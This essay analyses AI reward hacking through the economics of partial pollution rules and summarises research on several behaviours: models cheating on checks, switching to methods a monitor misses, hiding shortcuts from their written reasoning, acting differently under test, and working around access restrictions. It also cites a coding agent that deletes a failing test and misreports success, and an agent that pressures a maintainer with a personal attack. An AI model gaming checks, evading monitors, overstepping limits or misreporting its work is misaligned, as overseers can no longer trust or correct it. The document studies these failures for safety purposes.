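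These are side effects, not leakage, because the agents all worked under the same instructions. To measure leakage, researchers would need to compare runs with and without an added restriction. Suppose 100 runs produce 10 unauthorised ticket comments and 5 unauthorised emails. After a new rule against such comments, another 100 runs produce 2 comments and 9 emails. The leakage rate is the 4 extra emails divided by the 8 comments prevented, or 50 per cent. Without the first 100 runs, researchers would not see that emails had increased, and all 9 would look like ordinary carelessness.

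Agents may also behave differently in tests than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

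This is the reverse of what one might expect, since polluters near air monitors seem to behave better on days when the monitors are running. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged a test's purpose. If SABench has the same problem, its rates could overstate how often agents exceed their authority in a real office.

### A list of forbidden actions with a gap

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In two of these categories, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One involved data behind a fee or an access token, and the other involved limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all the cases minimal.

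The workaround counts as displacement if the restriction blocked only one route to the data, because the agent then used a route that the rule had left open. In that case the leakage rate was 100 per cent. If the restriction prohibited access to the data itself, the agent broke the rule instead.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes instructions with an obvious gap. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model submitted an invented tip through a police form. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never passed on for investigation.

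Nothing shows that the rule caused these form submissions, so they may not be a case of harm moving to the one outlet the rule had left open. The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and filling in a form is an obvious thing to do on a page that has one, whether or not buying things is banned. To find out whether the rule had an effect, Anthropic would have to run the same pages without the list of forbidden actions and compare the number of submissions.

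Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Like a ban on a whole class of chemicals, this has a drawback, because it rules out any test that needs the live internet.

### Rules that gain a patch after every loophole

Regulators more often respond to a gap by amending the rule. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when rules are amended repeatedly. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 are rebuilt from real regulations with known loopholes, without the later amendments that closed them. The other 40 contain planted loopholes, half in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds.

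In each round, a language model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes plans for getting a high score. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model works out which actions each plan involves and what they would achieve. Training then makes the first model more likely to write plans like the ones that scored best. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a patch, a new rule meant to close it. Later plans that violate the patch earn no reward.

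The trained model found loopholes matching an average of 61.25 per cent of the missing amendments. Liu and colleagues compared this with three methods that used the same number of plans but did not train the model:

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes, realistic | Planted loopholes, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent attempts | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated attempts, with each new patch added to the prompt | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
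| Prompts combined and varied over successive rounds | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training for reward | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

So the untrained model could already find most of what the trained one found. Training added 7.5 percentage points on the real regulations, and on the fictional ones it worked less well than making many attempts. But there is some evidence that training taught a more general skill. The best version of the model trained on real regulations beat models trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 points, although picking the best version exaggerates the advantage.

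The model may also have reproduced some of the real loopholes from its training data, since they had appeared in news reports and policy documents. In a simulation of American drug-patent rules, the patches followed the order of a 2003 law and a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, then reforms that Congress has debated but not passed. A model trained on text about all three could produce patches in the same order. But memorization can't be the whole explanation, because the model also found about half of the loopholes in the fictional worlds.

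Heavier penalties made little difference to how many loopholes the model found. Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative terms in the scoring system by factors from 0 to 20. With larger multipliers, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes. This is probably because a penalty applies only to outcomes that the scoring system already treats as bad. Heavier penalties can even make an unpenalised loophole the better choice, as the penalty on waste did with the toxic process in the chemical-plant example.

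Liu and colleagues also extended five of the real rule systems from 10 rounds to 100. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many patches addressed how an exploit looked rather than how it worked, so a slightly different version could get past them. Rules against bisphenol A had the same weakness when manufacturers could switch to bisphenol S.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing repeated displacement, because each patch restricts one loophole and leaves others open. But the number of loopholes the model finds doesn't measure the leakage rate. If a patch closes a loophole worth 100 points and the model then finds one worth 10, the count has doubled while the gain from exploiting the rules has fallen by 90 per cent. The early peak in scores suggests that many of the later loopholes were worth less.

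The training method also encourages the model to keep searching for loopholes, whereas a firm would stop once the next loophole was worth less than the legal fees. A plan's reward depends largely on how it ranks against other plans in the same round, so the best plan in a poor round still earns a high reward.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that ad hoc patches are insufficient, partly because models and the systems that score them adapt to each other and can come to share blind spots. SocioHack supports the claim about patches but doesn't test that explanation, because its simulator and scoring system stayed fixed throughout.

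Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage. The scores reflect how well a plan meets the simulated actor's goals and leave out losses to anyone else. One language model, Gemini 3 Flash, both simulates each plan's consequences and judges whether the plan matches a real amendment. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 matches, but that doesn't show that the plans would work outside the simulation.

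### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has measured both what a penalty targeted and something it left out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means earning the reward without properly doing the task.

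Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty seems to have changed the model's wording much more than its behaviour.

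In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, because models can learn to take more of them during training anyway. The run was also small and not part of any production model.

The effect resembles switching off an air monitor on bad days. The harm comes later if developers rely on the model's reasoning to catch shortcuts and miss the ones that no longer appear in it. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

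### A penalty that also reduced other cheating

Penalties can work well when developers can detect every offence. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining a set of numbers to reach a target. Each model could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the program that checked its answer. It earned a reward if the check passed, whether it had solved the puzzle or tampered with the files. The researchers could always tell which it had done, because the arithmetic is easy to verify.

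Khalifa and colleagues first trained the models on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which involved cheating. After further training for reward, one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on about 96 per cent of the puzzles. The researchers then repeated the reward training with a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for cheating, compared with a reward of 1 for passing the check.

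All three penalties cut cheating to below 20 per cent, and larger ones worked better. The share of puzzles that the model solved without cheating recovered and kept rising, so this was abatement. But even under the largest penalty, cheating earned a reward of 0.25 while failing earned nothing, so the model still did better by cheating on puzzles it couldn't solve. This may be why some cheating remained.

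Instructions not to modify the checking program reduced cheating faster but did much more damage. The share of puzzles the model really solved fell to zero with the stricter version and was about 40 per cent with the milder one. The strict instruction worked like a limit that a factory meets by shutting down. Removing the cheating examples before any training worked best. The model then hardly cheated and solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles.

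Khalifa and colleagues also tested the penalised models on two standard sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, which the penalty had not covered. They used another language model to judge what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests had done so by cheating. As the penalty increased, this share fell from 38 to 15 per cent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 per cent on LeetCodeDataset. The models cheated differently on these problems, by writing code to produce the answers that the visible tests expected instead of tampering with the checking program.

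This looks like negative leakage, since a penalty on one kind of cheating also reduced another. But much of the other cheating had come from the puzzle training. Before that training, the model cheated on only 3 per cent of HumanEval solutions, and it cheated more often than that afterwards, even with the penalty.

Other research suggests that bad behaviour can spread between tasks. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. If failures tend to rise together, fixing one may reduce the others, as with two pollutants that both come from burning coal. But the fact that failures rose together in this study doesn't prove that they would also fall together.

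Any cheating within the *Countdown-Code* puzzle requires editing a file, and the penalty covered every kind of edit, so it also wasn't a partial rule there. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always cheated by changing the checking program, while a smaller model changed the puzzle. Penalising only one of these edits would be a nearly ideal test of displacement, because the researchers could count exactly how much cheating moved to the other.

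Cheating is harder to detect in more realistic settings. Khalifa and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which a model first cheated openly on coding tasks. Under stronger training pressure, it learned to conceal its intentions when reasoning but still cheated at a high rate. A penalty that depends on detecting cheating would miss much of this hidden cheating.

### Costs that appear after the task ends

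A coding agent can also pass today's tests in a way that makes the program harder to maintain. The harm would then appear after the agent had finished, as when an abandoned well starts to leak after the driller has gone.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. In about 2 per cent of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent that had to update a set of tests deleted a failing one, then reported that it had converted the tests. The program passes its remaining tests, so the user may not discover the problem until a fault that the deleted test would have caught causes trouble.

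These rates cover only what agents did during a session, not any later harm from their work, and they don't show whether pressure to pass the tests caused the deletion. A researcher could compare agents that must pass every test with agents that may report a failure, then ask other programmers to modify the code six months later and record how long it takes. The stricter requirement might well lead to better code, because agents can also meet it by fixing faults. The researcher would need to count the tests as well as the failures, since an agent with 20 tests and one failure can raise its pass rate from 95 to 100 per cent by deleting the failing test.

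## How far the comparison between firms and AI agents holds

A coding agent that deletes a failing test meets the stated requirement but defeats its purpose, and people can likewise keep to the terms of a contract while defeating its purpose when it leaves something out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared the two problems in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation, and most real contracts are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every situation, working out terms for the foreseeable ones costs money, and a court can't enforce a term if it has no way to check the facts. People who design rewards for AI agents face similar obstacles. They can't think of everything that might go wrong, they have limited engineering time, and for some goals nobody knows how to write a reward that an agent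 can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that flawed rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

Other researchers have drawn similar comparisons. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, start from an economic model of a worker whose employer can measure only some tasks. They compare patching rewards to financial regulation, where banks respond to each new rule by finding activities it doesn't cover. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the view that aligning AI resembles the central problem of corporate governance, and Liu and colleagues treat regulations themselves as a kind of reward function. But these similarities don't show that AI agents shift harm as often, or as far, as firms do.

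### The argument and its premises

The argument for displacement has four premises:

1. The firm or agent pursues a goal that leaves out the harm.
2. A rule makes some forms of the harm costly and leaves others free.
3. The free forms are cheap substitutes for the costly ones.
4. Nobody notices the change and responds in time.

If all four are true, harm moves to the free forms and stays there. The argument doesn't say how much of it moves.

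A firm's profit leaves out most of the cost of its pollution, because other people bear it. Lawsuits and unhappy customers bring some of that cost back to the firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an employee arrives with their own interests, whereas a designer chooses an AI agent's goal. This seems to be a critical difference, since the agent's goal should in principle match the designer's. But the agent learns from the reward its designer wrote, which may not be the one the designer intended. Any gap between the two rewards creates a conflict of interest much like an employee's.

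Wang and Huang represent the size of this conflict with a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent works towards what the designer wants, and at 1 it works only towards its evaluation. A quality that the evaluation doesn't cover gets 80 per cent of its proper weight in the agent's decisions if the number is 0.2, and 10 per cent if it is 0.9. They suggest estimating the number by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which would let researchers test the premise about goals.

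Environmental statutes leave some harms unpenalised, and a penalty on an agent likewise covers only what somebody can detect. Wang and Huang argue that coverage shrinks as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can go wrong in combination. If every pair matters, an agent with 5 tools has 15 things to get right (5 tools and 10 pairs), and an agent with 20 tools has 210. Two checks per tool would cover 67 per cent of them in the first case and 19 per cent in the second. These percentages assume that every item is equally important and that each check covers only one. A broad check, such as a record of every file an agent changes, can cover many.

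Firms vary a lot in how easily they can switch to unregulated forms of harm. A rubber manufacturer can supply distant customers from another plant much more easily than a concrete manufacturer can. For agents, the best evidence comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which reports almost exactly the experiment that the *Countdown-Code* puzzles seemed suited to.

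Their model, Qwen3-8B, could cheat in three main ways. It could replace the program that checks its answer with one that accepts any answer, remove the check that it had used each number only once, or swap in an easier puzzle. The monitor could detect only the replaced program. After some initial training on examples that included cheating, the model cheated on 4.7 per cent of its attempts. After further training with no penalty, it replaced the checking program on most attempts. When the researchers penalised the cheating the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing the program but removed the check on repeated numbers in about 26 per cent of attempts. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty.

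This is displacement in the strict sense, because Ward and colleagues trained the model with and without the penalty and counted both kinds of cheating. They deliberately chose settings in which a penalty would have this effect, so the result doesn't show how common displacement is in practice.

The premise that nobody notices often holds for pollution, since governments took decades to add HFCs to the treaty on ozone. AI developers should be able to respond much faster, because they can record an agent's every action, rerun the same task, and retrain a model without asking a legislature. But they have to see the problem first, and in the puzzle experiment, a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen cheating fall to zero. An agent's expectations may also matter. *why do models task game* reports that one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, was more or less likely to exploit a task's scoring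 depending on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability.

Several kinds of displacement among firms now have an observed counterpart in AI systems:

| Among firms | Closest counterpart in agents | Status of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution moves from air to water | Cheating moves from a penalised method to one the monitor misses | Observed, in settings chosen to produce it |
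| A company replaces a banned chemical with a close relative | A model varies a loophole to get past a patch | Observed, in simulated rule systems |
| Production moves to a less regulated plant | An agent passes a forbidden step to another agent | Only conjectured |
| The air is cleaner on monitored days | A model's cheating depends on what it believes about oversight | Observed in one model |
| An air monitor misses readings on bad days | A model stops mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning | Observed in one small training run |
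| A driller goes bankrupt before its wells leak | Harm appears after the last step that a penalty counts | Only modelled |
| Firms apply cleaner methods at uncovered sites | A penalty on one kind of cheating also reduces another | Observed in one experiment |

Claude's workarounds on real websites come close to the case of moved production, but nobody has compared them with runs that had no restriction.

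### Differences that weaken the comparison

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot and a vase to show that human contracts rely on more than their written terms. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention vases. The worker will still walk around a vase, because a court might make them pay for breaking it, other employers might hear about it, and they would probably feel guilty. These expectations act as unwritten terms of the contract, and a robot with the same written reward has none of them.

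Firms face lawsuits and can lose their reputation, and much of their money is tied up in equipment they can't quickly move or replace. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that a firm must also register with a state, so anyone it harms has somebody to sue. AI agents have no comparable system of registration, and a court could collect damages from an agent only if the agent had assets to seize. These restraints limit how much harm firms move, so the evidence on firms might understate how much an agent would move. However, the company that runs an agent usually faces all these restraints, so they still matter when the company can see what its agent is doing.

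Unlike environmental regulators, designers can also train the agent to care about a rule's purpose. An agent that cared about the owner's belongings would avoid the lamp as well as the vase, even if the penalty mentioned only the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building agents that predict whether a community would consider an action wrong and, if so, count that against taking it, much as guilt deters people. They don't recommend building in a fixed list of values, because what people consider wrong depends on the situation. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, people may not mind a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred to them.

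It is unclear how well such training would hold up when a model has an incentive to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes language models that researchers first trained to follow a set of rules and, in some cases, the values behind them. After further training that rewarded cheating, these models produced hundreds of cheating solutions to coding tasks. A developer who teaches a model good values and then rewards it for violating them may therefore lose much of the benefit.

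Another difference is that an agent may cause harm by mistake. A steelworks that sends metal into the river is usually saving money, but an office agent that forwards the wrong email may have misunderstood the request. A penalty on that mistake gives the agent no reason to make a different one, and if the agent learns to check more carefully, several kinds of mistake could become rarer. *why do models task game* provides some evidence that exploiting a score isn't always a mistake, because the behavior depended on what the model believed about the grader, and a crude habit wouldn't.

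Displacement doesn't require a motive, though. Ward and colleagues also trained a language model with only 135 million parameters to answer simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. In one setting, the model earned a small bonus for using words like "actually" or "indeed", and a monitor penalised all of these words except "indeed". The model learned to say "indeed" consistently. Training reinforced whichever answers scored best, so the model didn't need to understand the monitor. Similarly, when customers leave a regulated factory for a cheaper rival, pollution moves without anybody trying to evade the rule.

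### Differences that strengthen it

An agent in training can try far more alternatives than a firm's lawyers and engineers can. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of restraining this search in three of their simulated rule systems. The unrestrained model found an average of 70 per cent of the known loopholes. The most effective restraint, which made the model's plans less varied, reduced this only to 57 per cent. When prompted to review its own plans, the model flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative.

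A model can also switch more easily than a company. To move production, a company has to find a site, buy machines and hire workers, whereas a model only has to write a different line of code. This could make displacement faster and more complete. Developers benefit from the same flexibility, because a model's existing behaviour doesn't tie up capital as an old boiler does.

Some of the harm may also be of a kind nobody has listed. Anthropic (2026) cites an incident in which a volunteer maintaining matplotlib, a software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure them into changing the decision. Nothing suggests that a rule against some other behaviour caused the attack, so it isn't evidence of displacement. But few designers would have thought to measure attacks on volunteers, and a study comparing harms before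 and after a rule would miss any kind it didn't measure.

### Why partial rules may still help

Most leakage rates that economists have measured are below 100 per cent, which suggests that partial rules on firms usually reduce total harm. There are exceptions, and tonnes emitted can be a poor measure of damage, but the evidence gives no general reason to avoid a rule just because it has gaps. If agents respond like firms, a designer who can penalise only some side effects should generally penalise those.

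The puzzle experiment fits this view. The penalty eliminated one kind of cheating, which had appeared in somewhere between half and all of the attempts, and added another kind in about a quarter of them. The leakage rate was therefore 25 to 50 per cent. This range is rough because two of the three training runs without a penalty collapsed, making them a poor baseline.

A leakage rate below 100 per cent may still make the penalty look better than it is. Without the penalty, the monitor would have flagged most of the model's attempts to cheat, and a sensible developer would not have released the model. With the penalty, the monitor would have flagged nothing, so the developer might have released it, much as a gap in air monitoring can let a county escape stricter rules. The penalty reduced cheating during training but could have exposed users to more of it.

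A more general reply is that a stronger optimiser may find more substitutes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical version of this concern. In their model, people value several qualities, the agent's reward counts only some of them, and limited resources mean that improving one quality eventually comes at the expense of another. In one example, the squares of four qualities can add up to no more than 100. Suppose a customer-service agent starts with speed and friendliness at 1 each and accuracy and privacy at 7 each, and its reward counts only speed and friendliness:

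| | Speed plus friendliness | Accuracy plus privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the agent gains 8 units of what its reward measures and loses 4 units of what the reward omits, equivalent to a leakage rate of 50 per cent. It then gains about 4 more units and loses another 10, a rate of about 240 per cent. People would be better off than at the start if a weak optimiser stopped halfway, but worse off if a strong one continued to the end.

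The result depends on the agent being able to trade each quality against the others and continuing until it can no longer improve its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can gain overall if they revise the reward at regular intervals, roughly as governments did with refrigerants.

There is very little evidence on whether more capable agents displace more harm. *Governing AI Agents* quotes a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, in which more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true one. This supports the concern, but the study examined flawed rewards in general, not the effect of adding a partial rule. Liu and colleagues trained two models of the same family, one more than twice the size of the other, and each found about 52 per cent of the known real-world loopholes. They say their results don't establish how loophole-finding changes with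 scale.

Greater ability might even make an agent too cautious. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent that can predict consequences in great detail may see that almost any action changes the world, even the weather. Under a general impact penalty, it would then do nothing unless the penalty was very small. So the reply about stronger optimisers is plausible, but neither theory nor experiment shows at what level of ability, if any, partial rules on agents stop being worthwhile.

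### Which remedies carry over

The benefit of wider coverage seems to apply well to AI agents. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised every kind of tampering in their puzzles, total cheating fell. Ward and colleagues penalised only one kind in their version, and another kind replaced it. The two experiments used different models, but the difference in results is what the economic theory predicts.

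Where wider coverage isn't possible, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economics to suggest weakening the reward for what can be measured. A school that pays teachers based on test results may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Likewise, a designer who can't reliably reward a self-driving car for being considerate to other drivers might reward it less for speed.

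Unpredictable checks may be easier to run on agents than on factories, because no technician has to visit the site. Suppose cheating earns an agent 1 point, failing honestly earns nothing, and a developer audits one attempt in ten at random. If the audit always catches cheating, any penalty above 10 points makes cheating worse, on average, than failing honestly. A designer can make the penalty as large as necessary, whereas a small driller can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns. But unpredictable checks help only if the inspector can recognise the harm. If a monitor can't detect a certain kind of cheating, the agent can switch to it without penalty.

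Advance bonds are harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent has no money to deposit. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to create legal responsibility. One is to register each agent to a person or company that must answer for everything it does and could post the bond. But the law rarely holds people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent. The other is to let agents own assets and be sued in their own name, as corporations can. *How to Count AIs* (2026) develops this second idea, proposing corporation-like entities for AIs. It argues that agents with goals tend to seek resources, so the threat of losing those resources could influence them. Nobody has tested this, and a bond's more immediate use is probably to make an agent's owner, and the owner's insurer, check what the agent does.

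A rule for a whole class of behaviour can stop an agent from switching to a close substitute. Liu and colleagues recommend patching how a loophole works rather than the score it produces. But a broad rule also blocks useful behaviour, just as a broad rule on chemicals blocks useful chemicals.

Ward and colleagues tested another remedy that has no close equivalent for firms. They added two small sets of artificial neurons to the model. Training adjusted the first set on every attempt, and the second only on attempts that the monitor did not flag. Flagged cheating still earned its full reward, so the model had little to gain by looking for a kind of cheating that the monitor would miss. After training, the researchers deleted the first set, which was the only one that had learned from flagged attempts. Cheating of every kind fell nearly to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was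 about 16 percentage points higher than before this training. The method can fail if the model comes to cheat on every attempt, because it then produces no honest solutions to learn from.
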